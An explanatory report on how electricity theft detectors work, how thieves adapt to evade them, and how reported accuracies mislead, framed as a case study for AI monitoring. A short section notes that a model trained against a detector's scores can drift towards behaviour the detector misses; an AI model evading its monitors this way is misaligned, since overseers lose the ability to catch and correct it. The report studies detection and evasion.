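# How Deployed Detectors Degrade When People Adapt: Electricity Theft and AI Monitoring

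## What electricity theft detection is and how it works

Electricity theft detection means finding an electricity company's customers who use power without paying for all of it. The company cannot visit every customer, so it uses meter readings and account records to score how suspicious each one is. It sends technicians to the customers with the highest scores and uses what they find to improve the next round of scoring. A detector is any rule or model that produces these scores, from a simple check for falling consumption to a large neural network.

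### Losses, causes and scale

Every grid takes in more energy than its customers pay for. Part of the gap is technical loss, the energy that turns into heat because wires and transformers resist the current. The rest is non-technical loss, the electricity that the utility delivered but did not bill because of theft, faulty meters or billing errors.

*Non-Technical Electricity Losses*, a review, distinguishes customers who tamper with a meter to make it under-record from those who bypass it. It also lists billing irregularities as a cause of losses, whether accidental (a failure in the billing system) or deliberate. *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Glauner, Meira and colleagues, 2016) adds bribed meter readers, broken meters and unmetered supply. This mix of causes complicates detection because a broken meter and a tampered one can produce identical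 readings.

Brazil's electricity regulator, ANEEL, reports technical and non-technical losses separately. According to Canal Solar's *Almost one-sixth of the energy injected into the grid was lost*, technical losses took 7.2% of the energy that entered the distribution networks in 2025 and non-technical losses took 7.1%. The non-technical losses came to 45 TWh, worth R$11.5 billion. Two companies, Light in Rio de Janeiro and Amazonas Energia, accounted for 31.2% of these losses while serving 5.8% of the low-voltage market, which consists mainly of homes and small businesses. Campos (2024) gives much higher regional figures for 2023, with theft equal to 46.2% of the low-voltage market in the North and more than 100% in the state of Amazonas. These figures are higher partly because Campos divides by the energy that paying low-voltage customers received, while ANEEL divides by all the energy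 that entered the network.

Figures from elsewhere are harder to separate by cause. Nigeria's distributors billed 81.14% of the value of the energy they received in 2025, and the worst of them billed only 60.99%, according to the regulator's report as covered in Shuaibu's *Nigeria* (2026). The regulator blames theft, poor energy accounting and the distributors' inability to bill at the tariff it allows. In South Africa, theft, meter tampering and illegal prepaid tokens cost the national utility Eskom R6.6 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to Mawson's *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft* (2026).

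The Retail Energy Code Company (RECCo) estimates that up to 2,837 GWh of electricity and 1,069 GWh of gas are stolen in Britain each year. That much electricity is about a sixteenth of Brazil's non-technical loss. *A comprehensive analysis of energy theft in the UK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) values the energy stolen in 2023 at between £830 million and £1.388 billion, a range so close to RECCo's that it probably comes from the same study. The energy regulator, Ofgem (2025), later repriced the same stolen volume at autumn 2024 rates, which roughly halved the estimate to £457–760 million, or about £27 on each consumer's yearly bill.

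Capgemini, the consultancy that produced that estimate, had trouble getting the data it wanted and, according to RECCo, relied more heavily on what was available, including confirmed theft cases. The estimate is therefore likely to miss the same kinds of theft as the detectors and tip-offs that led to those cases.

Honest customers pay for much of the loss. In 2025 the regulator, ANEEL, let Brazilian distributors recover R$7.9 billion of the R$11.5 billion through tariffs. The companies had to absorb the rest, which gives them a reason to look for theft. Canal Solar (2026) quotes a manager at ANEEL as saying that without theft, Amazonas Energia's tariff could be almost 13% lower and Light's residential tariff 9.1% lower.

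### One campaign, from readings to retraining

A campaign begins with meter readings. A traditional meter shows a running total, so the company calculates average daily use by subtracting the previous reading from the current one and dividing by the number of days between them. If the total has risen by 310 kWh in 31 days, the customer averaged 10 kWh a day.

The company uses these averages to build features, the numbers a detector takes as input. The best-known feature measures a sudden drop. A household that averaged 20 kWh a day last July and 10 this July has a ratio of 0.5, which is low enough to attract attention, although the drop may only mean that a child has left home. Some of the detectors that Glauner and colleagues surveyed compare a customer with the average for the residential area. Others add the type of business, the voltage, the kind of meter, or a rating from 0 to 5 of how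 reliably the customer pays bills. Glauner and colleagues had found in earlier work that it also helps to include the share of neighbours whom inspectors had visited and the share they had caught.

The detector then combines the features into one score per customer, and the company sorts its customers by score. How far down the list its crews get depends mostly on how many crews it has. In Maharashtra, in western India, the state distribution company runs a model that continuously checks more than 50 criteria, including past consumption, sudden spikes or drops in demand, and signs of tampering. It has 190 inspection squads. The Hitavada's *MSEDCL detects over 28,000 power theft cases in 3 months* (2026) reports that the company detected 27,964 thefts worth 66.28 crore rupees, or about 23,700 rupees each. That total is weak evidence of the list's quality unless we also know how many visits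 found nothing.

The technician who visits the address has to establish whether theft occurred. HEDNO, the Greek network operator, treats a broken seal or unjustifiably low consumption as a reason to inspect further rather than as proof. Once it confirms a theft, it restores the metering and charges the responsible person for the unrecorded electricity.

The recorded result of an inspection is the label, and it can be wrong. Glauner and colleagues noticed that some customers labeled "honest" in their own data were probably fraudsters. They suggest that the customer may have bribed or threatened the technician, or hidden the fraud too well for the inspection to reveal it, or that somebody may have processed the data wrongly.

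Finally, the company adds the new labels to the old ones, retrains the detector and produces the next list. In the usual set-up, customers who haven't been visited have no label and aren't used in retraining, so each list affects the data used to produce the next one.

Even a busy inspection campaign recovers little of the lost energy. Light found 28,193 irregularities in the first half of 2026 and recovered 4.4 GWh, according to Petronotícias' *AS DISTRIBUIDORAS DE ENERGIA NO BRASIL ESTÃO SOFRENDO O MAIOR ATAQUE*. At the 2025 rate, Light and Amazonas Energia together lose around 7,000 GWh in six months, more than a thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to Light, because stopping a theft today also saves energy next year.

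### What monthly readings and smart meters show

A monthly meter reading gives the company one total for thirty days. The company can see that a household's recorded use is half what it was a year ago, or much lower than its neighbours', but not which day the drop began or at what hours use is low. Some companies read meters only once a year, so theft can continue for many months before a total looks unusual.

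Smart meters record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, so thirty days yield 2,880 or 1,440 readings. From these, the company can see how consumption changes around lunch, at night, and between weekdays and weekends. It can also see the highest demand in any interval and long runs of zeros in a house where people clearly live.

Frequent readings also help with a check that needs no detector. The company measures the energy going down a line, subtracts what the customers' meters on that line recorded and what the wires should have lost as heat, and treats the remainder as non-technical loss. This gives an independent total, which does not depend on whom the detector suspects. The check can narrow the loss to a street but not to a house. It also has trouble detecting small thefts, because they fall within the error of the heat estimate. Glauner and colleagues describe a test on 30 customers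 with half-hourly readings over six days, in which the method caught 22% of cases when theft stood at 1%, 78% at 2%, 98% at 3% and every case from 4% upwards. They think the approach is unrealistic in fast-growing grids because the layout of the network keeps changing, equipment failures distort the calculation, and the company has to read every meter on the line at the same moment.

Neither kind of meter records power that goes around it. A household with a second, illegal connection still sends genuine readings for the power that passes through its meter, and a building with no account doesn't appear in the data. A meter loaded with an illegal Eskom prepaid token can also measure consumption correctly, because the fraud is in the payment. The switch to smart meters has been slow in some places. Eskom ended its 2026 financial year almost 190,000 installations short of its smart meter target,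 and a company in that position has to run detectors on data from both kinds of meter.

### From expert rules to neural networks

The first detectors were rules that specialists wrote by hand, such as one that flags any customer whose consumption falls by at least half within a year. Computer scientists call a collection of these rules an expert system. A plain rule has a strict cutoff, so this one would miss a fall of 49%. Fuzzy logic instead assigns each customer a degree of suspicion. Inspectors can understand and challenge both kinds of rule, but someone has to think of each rule in advance.

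Machine learning fits the rule to labelled examples instead. A support vector machine treats each customer as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and finds the boundary that separates thieves from honest customers with the widest margin. One version in the survey by Glauner and colleagues used 25 monthly readings per customer from Kuala Lumpur, together with the bill-payment rating, and found 53% of the thieves in its test data. Its developers later passed its output through fuzzy rules to bring back expert judgement, and this version found 72%, according to the survey. On a larger set of about 700,000 Brazilian customers, a support vector machine did only slightly better than chance, ranking a thief above an honest customer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

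Boosted trees came into use alongside these methods. A decision tree sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the mistakes left by the earlier ones. The approach suits utility records, which mix readings with tariff codes and meter types. *Data-Driven Machine Learning Methods for Nontechnical Losses of Electrical Energy Detection*, a 2023 review, cites a 2021 detector built on RUSBoost, a form of boosting that discards honest customers at random until their number is closer to that of the thieves. Other techniques in the review create artificial thefts that resemble real ones. Researchers use both because a model trained on a handful of thieves among thousands of honest customers can score well by classifying everyone as honest.

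Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of adjustable weights. An early one, trained on features from about 22,000 customers, classified 87% of its test customers correctly but missed seven in ten thieves. Later networks learn their own features from nearly raw readings. *EnThM* (2026) describes a convolutional network, a type that slides small filters along the data. This one was intended to detect the regular pattern of normal consumption and the loss of that pattern under theft. The paper also covers long short-term memory networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The newest designs include information about how customers connect to the grid. *Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* (2026) combines a memory network with a graph network that represents these connections, and *Towards Intelligent Energy Security* (2026) proposes something similar.

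It is uncertain how much these methods have improved detection in the field. *EnThM* argues that most earlier methods need too much computation for real-time use, and *Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* argues that current approaches neglect the constraints of real deployment. Ten years earlier, Glauner and colleagues had argued that the choice of algorithm often matters less than people suppose, and that more representative data would help but simply adding more data would not. Developments since then give little reason to disagree with them.

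### The terms for judging a detector

The British tip-off service Stay Energy Safe estimates that one in 150 homes has stolen energy (Hempsted, 2025, *Estimated £1.5bn of energy is stolen in Great Britain every year*). At that rate, a town of 150,000 homes would have 1,000 that have stolen energy and 149,000 that haven't. The base rate, the share of all homes that have stolen energy, is 0.67%.

Suppose a detector flags 800 of the thieves and 7,450 of the honest households. Its recall, the share of all real cases that it finds, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that prove to be real, is 800 out of 8,250, or just under 10%. Utilities call precision the hit rate, and at this rate about nine in ten of the crews' visits are wasted. Accuracy, the share of all customers whom the detector sorts correctly, is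 almost useless here because a detector that flagged nobody would score 99.3%.

With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same detector can therefore have very different precision in different places, depending on how common theft is. Kasumba (2025) found theft rates above 75% in outlying municipalities of Lubumbashi, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. At a theft rate of 75%, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision rises to 98%.

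These numbers describe a detector's performance at one time and place, and other terms describe what goes wrong when it is used elsewhere or later. Selection bias is the error that arises because inspected customers differ from uninspected ones, as when a company has sent its crews mainly to a few neighbourhoods. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a detector was trained on and those it meets in use, while the relationship between inputs and theft stays the same. Glauner and colleagues imagine a small inland city where the weather makes consumption vary widely through the year. These variations trigger many inspections, so most of the labels come from that city. The company then uses the detector in a large coastal city where consumption hardly varies.

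Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a detector's input data and which customers are stealing. For example, a sharp fall in metered consumption is much weaker evidence of theft after thousands of households install solar panels.

Adaptive evasion means deliberately changing behaviour to avoid being flagged. Ofgem has seen evidence that British suspects switch supplier once suspicion arises, which leaves the new supplier with no easy way to learn of the earlier investigation. Evasion can cause concept drift, because a warning sign becomes less useful as thieves stop showing it. The spread of solar panels can also cause drift, but it happens regardless of the detector, whereas evaders shift towards behaviour the detector misses.

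### Why the case bears on AI monitoring

Companies that offer AI services also run detectors. Some look for AI misuse, meaning harmful use of a service by its users, and others for AI misbehaviour, meaning harmful or deceptive action by an AI model itself. People who misuse AI can respond to being watched, as electricity thieves do. Ofgem describes widespread social media content that teaches people to steal energy and avoid detection, and advice on getting past an AI company's filters can spread the same way.

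Checks are expensive in both electricity theft detection and AI monitoring. A utility pays for a technician's visit, and an AI company may need a skilled person to read a long record and decide whether a request about network security, for example, came from a defender or an intruder. When violations are rare and each check is expensive, companies have few confirmed cases for training or testing a detector.

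The comparison with electricity theft fits AI misbehaviour less well, because a model can come to evade a detector without anyone intending it. A thief has to find out what inspectors look for, but if developers train a model against a detector's scores, the training can push the model's behaviour towards whatever the detector misses.

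## How people have changed their behaviour to avoid detection

Electricity thieves have responded to meters, inspectors and investigations in five main ways. They steal less, change the method, change the time or place, move to another account or supplier, or corrupt the inspection. Most of the evidence comes from police, regulators, utilities and the press, and it covers cases that somebody eventually found, so it can show that a response exists but rarely how common it is.

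### The Puerto Rico case

In 2009 an electric utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to help investigate widespread thefts that it linked to its new smart meters. The FBI sent an alert to selected people in the industry and law enforcement in May 2010, and KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site, published parts of it. According to the FBI, this was the first known report of criminals compromising such meters.

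The FBI, citing confidential sources, said it believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter manufacturer were altering meters for cash and training others to do the same. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. An altered meter typically cut the customer's bill by 50% to 75%. The utility read the meter remotely, and the meter still reported consumption, so it seemed to be working normally.

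Some customers tampered with their meters at night, when the air conditioning was on, and stopped during working hours, when a technician might visit. A technician who came during the day could have found the meter measuring correctly.

The utility spot-checked meters and found that about 10% had been altered. The published extracts don't include its method for choosing the meters. If it chose them at random, 10% is a fair estimate for all its customers, but if it started with suspicious addresses, the true share was probably lower.

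The FBI estimated that losses could reach $400 million a year, which is probably best read as an upper limit. If 10% of customers underpay by 50% to 75%, the utility loses 5% to 7.5% of what it should bill. To lose $400 million, the utility would have to be owed $5.3 billion to $8 billion a year, unless the altered meters belonged to unusually heavy users. The FBI didn't name the utility. KrebsOnSecurity pointed out that only the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority was anywhere near large enough, and the authority did not respond to its questions.

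The FBI predicted with "medium confidence" that this kind of fraud would spread as smart meters did. A recent Greek case looks similar. In June 2026, police broke up an alleged ring. AlphaTV's *Ρευματοκλοπές κατά παραγγελία* (2026) reported that the ring altered digital meters to record less electricity. iefimerida.gr's *Έτσι έκλεβε ρεύμα η συμμορία που εξαρθρώθηκε* (2026) reported that the case file covers more than 101 people, and its *Θεσσαλονίκη* (2026) put the damage to HEDNO at more than €9 million. Three of the accused are free on bail, and the charges remain allegations.

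### Stealing less and changing the method

The customers with altered meters in Puerto Rico still paid a quarter to a half of what they owed. Partial theft like this doesn't produce the long runs of zeros that stand out in smart meter data, but nothing in the alert suggests that customers chose the size of the reduction for that reason.

Thieves may also leave some consumption on the meter simply because they use so much. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data*, studied 310,786 customers in Zhejiang, China, including 4,501 whom inspectors had confirmed as thieves. Even while stealing, the thieves had higher recorded consumption than normal customers. A detector that flagged only households with lower recorded use than their neighbours would miss many of them, whether or not they were trying to hide. Deliberately leaving some consumption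 on the meter to avoid detection is the least well documented of the five responses, and researchers have mostly studied it through simulation.

Changes in method are easier to document. In Karachi, Pakistan, many households used to take power by hooking a wire onto bare overhead cables. In 2015, K-Electric, the city's only distributor, began replacing these with twisted, insulated cables that are much harder to tap. But people found new ways to connect over time, according to *The Economic and Environmental Effects of Infrastructure Improvements* (Ahmad, Ali and colleagues, 2022).

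K-Electric has since reported other methods of theft. *KE's Anti Theft Drive Removes Illegal UndergroundCables in Korangi* (2024) describes illegal underground cables that supplied 595 houses and 70 shops. In January 2026 the company reported "new ways to steal electricity", including disguised cables, in an industrial area where its crews had already carried out several removal drives (K-Electric, 2026). These are the company's accounts of its own successes, and they don't show whether the hidden cables were installed before or after the drives.

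Some methods evade visual inspection rather than analysis of the company's data. In November 2026 a utility team in Lucknow, India, found meters that looked intact from outside but did not record consumption properly, according to the Gujarati news site Akila News. An inspector who checked only the seal and casing would pass such a meter.

### Changing the time or place

Especially in summer, many households in Karachi avoid detection by putting up their hooks at night and taking them down early in the morning, so crews working in the daytime don't see them. The loss still shows up in the independent total for the line, and hourly measurements would show that it happens at night, but neither identifies the houses responsible.

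Illegal Bitcoin miners in Malaysia move between empty shops and deserted houses and conceal the heat and noise of their machines to avoid detection, according to The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025). The authorities search for them with drones that detect heat and handheld sensors that pick up irregular power use. The German broadcaster DW reports that the state utility, Tenaga Nasional, found illegal mining at 13,827 premises and lost more than $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025.

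Bitcoin miners who steal electricity may move between premises to avoid detection. A newly occupied shop has little consumption history, so a detector that looks for a fall from last year's level has nothing to compare with current use. They may also move for other reasons, such as finding cheap space. Malaysia's deputy energy minister took the miners' mobility as a sign of organised crime. In May 2026 his successor said that miners had turned up in residential areas as well as business premises, and put the loss at RM700 million a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin mining power theft costs nation RM700 mil a year*.

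People can also steal from a line other than the one that serves them. K-Electric reports in *KE continues crackdown on electricity theft* (2025) that it found illegal wiring between lines with different levels of loss. K-Electric cuts the power for more hours a day on lines with high losses, so households there may be drawing from a nearby line to get power for longer. The stolen energy then counts as a loss on the second line, and inspectors guided by the independent total go to the wrong street.

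### Moving to another supplier

British households can choose their energy supplier, and suspects have switched supplier to escape investigation. Ofgem (2025) calls switching when suspicion arises "a known method to avoid detection". The old supplier cannot block the switch or mark the customer as a possible offender, and its licence does not require it to keep investigating a meter that now belongs to a competitor, so in practice the investigation stops.

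Customers suspected of stealing electricity can evade an investigation by switching supplier, without changing how they steal. The first supplier has to drop the case before it can confirm the theft, so it may never obtain a label for that customer. Ofgem doesn't report how many suspects switch.

In June 2025 Ofgem approved a central service that will collect suspected cases from suppliers and network operators, check the evidence and pass the strongest to a new Energy Theft Unit. This could keep a suspicion active beyond the supplier that first raised it. Some suppliers doubted that the service would deter theft, and two respondents to the consultation questioned whether it would achieve even the 1% reduction in theft it needed to pay for itself. Ofgem expected some thieves to keep stealing until they saw evidence that the unit was effective.

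In a city with a single electricity distributor, such as Karachi, a suspect cannot switch suppliers. The closest alternative would be to open another account under a different name, but there is little public evidence on how often people do this.

### Corrupting the inspection

The employees in the Puerto Rico case worked for the organisation that was supposed to catch the theft. Evidence from elsewhere is less direct. Glauner and colleagues suspected that bribes and threats had caused some of the false "honest" labels in their data, but they observed neither.

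People can also use pressure to keep an illegal connection after a crew has found it. Ahmad and colleagues report that in parts of Karachi, the influence of local mafias makes it difficult to remove illegal connections or disconnect people who don't pay. Informal groups there sell connections for an upfront charge and a monthly fee, so they have a financial interest in keeping them in place.

Thefts can also go unrecorded without corruption. Ofgem learned that British engineers who find theft often hesitate to report it because they are unsure whom to tell or how. Thefts they don't report are never labelled in the data, so the effect is much the same as with corruption.

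### What field studies found after new cables and meters

Individual cases show that people adapt, but not whether adaptation cancels out the gains from a new defence. The Karachi cables provide the best test of that. Ahmad, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Environmental Effects of Making Electricity Infrastructure Excludable*, followed 2,163 feeder lines, each supplying many neighbourhoods, from January 2018 to October 2020. They measured an independent total, the share of the energy sent down each line that the company did not bill. This share includes some energy lost as heat in the wires.

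K-Electric installed the cables on different lines at different times. The researchers compared the change on each line after its first new cables were installed with the change over the same months on lines that had none, adjusting for differences between local offices. Losses fell by 8.2 percentage points, or 31% of the average, and the effect lasted for at least two years. The number of registered customers rose by 6.5%. Billed consumption rose by 9% among customers who already had accounts, which suggests that some of them had been using an illegal connection alongside their legal one.

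The researchers also checked whether theft had moved to nearby lines without the new cables. That would have raised losses on those lines and made the cables look more effective than they were. The results were similar when the researchers excluded lines with a neighbour within 100, 300 or 500 metres. K-Electric had tried to keep theft from moving by converting adjoining areas one after another, so a company that protected scattered streets might see more of it move.

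The evidence from Karachi suggests that some people found new ways to connect, but the cables kept most of their effect during the period studied. K-Electric's reports of underground and disguised cables begin in 2024, after these data end. The journal version, *Down to the Wire* (Ahmad, Ali and colleagues, 2025), also attributes the lower losses mainly to a fall in unbilled consumption.

Studies of new meters are harder to interpret because they often measure only what the meter records. The International Growth Centre's *Prepaid electricity* summarises a study of about 4,000 households in Cape Town that the city switched to prepaid meters in 2014. Their recorded electricity use fell by 13% and stayed lower throughout the two-year study. The summary attributes this to customers managing their consumption better. Recorded use would also have fallen if some households had begun to bypass their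 meters, so a study that tracks theft needs a separate measurement of the total electricity supplied through the same lines.

Hu and colleagues compared recorded electricity consumption in Zhejiang in the 30 days before and after inspectors caught each thief. Thieves' recorded consumption rose significantly, while normal customers' stayed about the same. The inspectors recorded 4,626 cases among the 4,501 thieves in nearly two years, so at most 125 people, or 2.8%, were caught more than once. Being caught may have stopped the others for good, but inspectors may not have gone back to check, and some thieves may have started stealing again in a way that nobody noticed.

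*Technology and Audit Interventions to Combat Theft in Pakistan's Power Sector* (Burgess and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore that should separate the effect of inspections from that of better cables. The researchers planned to assign 120 high-loss transformers at random to three groups of 40. One group gets theft-resistant cables, another gets much more frequent inspections, and the third continues as before. Meters on the transformers independently measure the total electricity supplied. The researchers also track unpaid bills, because a household that can no longer steal may accept a legal connection and then refuse to pay. The registration, last updated in March 2026, contains no results.

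### Whether theft spreads between neighbours

Glauner and colleagues set out two hypotheses that bear on whether inspectors who find an electricity thief should search the rest of the street. The first is that a discovered theft makes further discoveries nearby more likely for a while, because neighbours share knowledge of how to steal. The second is that it makes them less likely, because people become aware of inspections and are afraid for a while.

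Both effects could operate at once, and Glauner and colleagues proposed a model that would allow for this. They start from a Hawkes process, in which each event raises the rate of future events by an amount that fades with time, and suggest adding a term for deterrence. A simple version would be

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [α e^(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)) − γ e^(−δ(*t* − *t*ᵢ))],

where λ(*t*) is the rate at which thefts come to light in a neighbourhood at time *t*, μ is the usual rate, and the sum runs over earlier discoveries at times *t*ᵢ. The size of the knowledge effect is α and the size of the fear effect is γ, while β and δ determine how quickly each fades. The rate cannot fall below zero. If fear is stronger at first but fades sooner, discoveries become rarer after a raid and later rise above their old level. Glauner and colleagues suggested fitting one such process to each cluster of customers and using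 its rate as an input to the detector, but they did not test the idea.

Theft clusters geographically, but that doesn't establish that one household learned from another. Neighbours may share the same poor wiring, low incomes or seller of illegal connections. Inspection crews may also search more thoroughly near a confirmed thief, which would produce clusters of discoveries even if theft were evenly spread. *Neighborhood Features Help Detecting Non-Technical Losses in Big Data Sets* (Glauner, State and colleagues, 2016) found that neighbourhood features improved prediction in data on about 700,000 customers and 400,000 inspections, which the clustering of theft helps to explain.

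No study seems to have tested the two hypotheses directly on electricity theft. The closest evidence comes from unpaid television licences in Austria. *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (Drago, Mengel and Traxler, 2020) describes a field experiment in which only some households received enforcement letters. According to Hertie School's *contagious compliance*, evaders who got no letter but lived near a recipient became more likely to comply. The effect on each evader was small, but in total it came close to the direct effect of the letters. It was concentrated among close neighbours and weaker where many recipients lived near one another.

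This supports the idea that fear spreads, but the experiment could hardly have detected the spread of knowledge, because nobody needs a neighbour's help to leave a television licence unpaid. Illegal power connections often require skill or a seller. The insiders in Puerto Rico reportedly trained others, and Ofgem describes theft as a service that organised groups sell in Britain. Where people rely on sellers, a new method may spread among a seller's customers across a city rather than from house to house.

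### Adaptation to a detector's scores

Nearly all of this evidence concerns things thieves can see, such as a meter, a cable, an inspector or a sign that the supplier is suspicious. Customers don't see the score a machine-learning model gives them. They could learn about it by noticing who gets a visit, but the field evidence rarely shows whether they do.

A detector's failure doesn't prove that people evaded it. Hu and colleagues report that in Hangzhou, several models that the Chinese utility State Grid had used found no thieves when crews checked the customers they had flagged. Hu and colleagues' own model reached a precision of 15% in August 2019. Thieves may have learned to avoid the behaviour that the earlier models flagged, or those models may never have worked well there.

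To tell evasion from deterrence, a utility would need records from before and after it introduced a detector, including an independent measure of total losses in the same area. If the detector finds fewer cases and total losses also fall, it has probably deterred some theft. If it finds fewer cases but losses stay the same, thieves may have switched to methods it misses, though the detector may also have got worse for unrelated reasons. Random inspections could then help find the cause, because they also reach customers to whom the detector gave low scores.

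## What a reported accuracy says about performance in the field

Papers on electricity theft detection often report accuracies above 90%. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to what a utility's crews will find if theft was far more common in the test data than in the utility's territory, or if the thefts were simulated.

### Why precision depends on how common theft is

In *SearchFromFree*, a study of evasion, Li, Yang and Sun (2020) trained a neural network that classified daily smart-meter records as honest or theft with 97.5% accuracy and a false positive rate of 2.58%. Half of the records were thefts, so the accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of honest records classified correctly, which puts the recall at 97.6%.

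Suppose a utility runs a detector with these error rates on 100,000 customers, of whom 1% steal. It flags 976 of the 1,000 thieves and about 2,554 of the 99,000 honest customers, so its precision is 28%. If only 0.1% steal, it flags 98 of the 100 thieves and about 2,577 honest customers, and its precision is under 4%.

The table applies the same error rates to other base rates. The 18.8% rate comes from *Towards Intelligent Energy Security*, which describes it as a realistic reflection of field conditions. That rate includes other anomalies as well as theft. The British rate, one home in 150, is the tip-off service's estimate.

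| Share of cases that are theft | Where the share comes from | Precision | Wasted visits per theft found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Li and colleagues' simulated data | 97% | 0.03 |
| 18.8% | *Towards Intelligent Energy Security* | 90% | 0.1 |
| 8.5% | State Grid's public dataset | 78% | 0.3 |
| 1% | Example | 28% | 2.6 |
| 0.67% | British homes | 20% | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | Example | 4% | 26 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the utility would need a false positive rate of just under 0.1%, about 26 times lower than this one, for half of its visits to find theft.

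At a 1% base rate, the detector's accuracy is 97.4%, which hides the problem and is still below the 99% from flagging nobody. Recall alone is no better, since a detector that flags everybody finds every thief. For example, Glauner, Boechat and colleagues (2016) report in *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* that the support vector machine tested on Brazilian customers had a recall of 74% in a sample where 5% of inspections had found an irregularity, but it also flagged 64% of the regular customers. Crews visiting everyone it flagged would have found an irregularity at 5.7% of addresses, compared with 5% if they had chosen from the sample at random.

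Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen thief above a randomly chosen honest customer. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but a utility can't use it to predict its hit rate. *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection* reports an AUC of 0.91, a recall of 69% and an F1 score of 0.54. F1 combines precision and recall, so these figures imply a precision of about 45%. The paper's other scores imply that about 8.5% of the test cases were thefts. At a 1% base rate, the same detector would have a precision of about 8%.

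The unit being scored also matters. Li and colleagues scored single days, so each honest customer is scored 365 times a year. A false positive rate of 2.58% means about nine false alarms per honest customer per year. If errors were independent across days, more than half of honest customers would be falsely flagged at least once within 30 days. A utility would therefore need a rule for combining many days into one decision, and the daily error rate doesn't determine how well such a rule would work.

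Reporting has been slow to improve. In their 2016 survey, Glauner and colleagues found very few papers that reported precision. *Supervised Machine Learning for Electricity Theft Detection* (Rahaman and Idris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies published between 2012 and 2024 and concluded that 54% lacked robust evaluation metrics.

### The Irish and Chinese datasets

Much of the research relies on two public datasets. The older one comes from a trial that Ireland's energy regulator ran to test how smart meters affect electricity use. More than 5,000 homes and businesses agreed to take part, according to the Commission for Energy Regulation's *CER Smart Metering Project* (2012). Their meters recorded consumption every half hour from July 2009 to December 2010. The Irish Social Science Data Archive's *Daylight Saving Time* divides this period into a six-month benchmark and an active year.

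The trial had nothing to do with theft, and researchers assume that every participant was honest. This is plausible, because people who steal electricity have a good reason not to volunteer for a metering study. But if a few participants did steal, the data include their real thefts as examples of honest behaviour.

The other dataset, released by State Grid, includes real thieves and contains daily readings from January 2014 to October 2016 for 42,372 customers. State Grid labelled 3,615 of them, or 8.5%, as thieves. Finardi, Campiotti and colleagues note in *Electricity Theft Detection with self-attention* (2020) that about a quarter of the values are missing and that the data do not show when any theft took place.

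The missing dates are a serious limitation because a thief's 34 months of readings may include months before the theft began and months after inspectors ended it. If thieves' recorded consumption rose after they were caught, as it did in Zhejiang, a model could do well partly by recognising customers who had already been caught, which doesn't help inspectors decide whom to visit next.

Finardi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.926 on these data. An earlier neural network had reached about 0.79, but nearly all of the 100 customers it ranked most suspicious were labelled thieves. Field results in China have been much more modest. In Hangzhou, State Grid's staff visited 20 customers listed by Hu and colleagues and confirmed three thefts, a precision of 15%. They strongly suspected six more customers but found no clear evidence. With so few visits, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere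 from 3% to 38%.

### Six formulas for simulated theft

The Irish data contain no known theft, so researchers simulate it. They usually take a day of honest readings and apply one of six formulas, which Li and colleagues list. In the table, *m*ₜ is the true reading in period *t* and *m̄* is the day's average. The factors α and βₜ are random numbers between 0.1 and 0.8, with α drawn once per day and βₜ drawn again for each reading.

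| Reported reading | What the detector sees | Reported total for the day |
|---|---|---|
| α*m*ₜ | The usual daily pattern, scaled down | 10% to 80% of the true total |
| βₜ*m*ₜ | A lower and more jagged pattern | About 45% |
| 0 for part of the day, otherwise *m*ₜ | A run of zeros | Depends on the length of the run |
| *m̄* | A flat line | Unchanged |
| βₜ*m̄* | Random jumps with no daily pattern | About 45% |
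| The day's readings in reverse order | Evening use in the morning and the reverse | Unchanged |

The flat line and the reversed day don't reduce the energy billed, so they represent theft only where the price changes with the time of day.

Several of the formulas produce patterns that a real household almost never would. No family uses exactly the same amount of power in all 48 half-hours, and few have a demand that jumps around at random all day. A neural network can learn to spot these patterns and score very well without learning anything about thieves. The scaled-down day is the most realistic of the six and probably the hardest to detect. It resembles what the altered meters in Puerto Rico reported, and with α at 0.8 it could easily be an honest day in a slightly smaller home. A detector can do poorly on this formula and still have a high average score over all six.

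The formulas also treat each day separately, whereas real theft begins at some point, may continue for years, and may stop when an inspector is likely to visit. Because the formulas work by altering readings, they can't represent theft through illegal prepaid tokens or a second connection, which leave the meter's own readings genuine. Researchers usually train and test on the same six formulas, so a high score doesn't show that the detector would detect theft that follows a different pattern. Training on five formulas and testing on the sixth would be fairer, though the thefts would still be invented.

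The method also makes theft far too common in the data. *Deep Recurrent Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Networks with Random Tuning* (2018) applied all six formulas to each customer's record, producing six theft records for every honest one. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) also had more theft data than honest data.

The 2018 paper balanced its data by generating artificial honest records, and describes doing so before dividing the data into training and test sets. That order is risky because each artificial record is a blend of similar real ones. If some of those real records land in the test set, the model has already trained on something very close to them. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a dataset about telephone customers who cancel their contracts, found that creating artificial cases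 before the split inflated the test score, whereas giving the rare cases more weight at the same stage did not.

### Random splits and splits by date

To test a detector, researchers hold back some of their data. Most choose the held-back cases at random, which mixes old and new cases in both the training and test sets. A utility has to train its detector on past data and use it on future data, so a split by date is closer to its situation.

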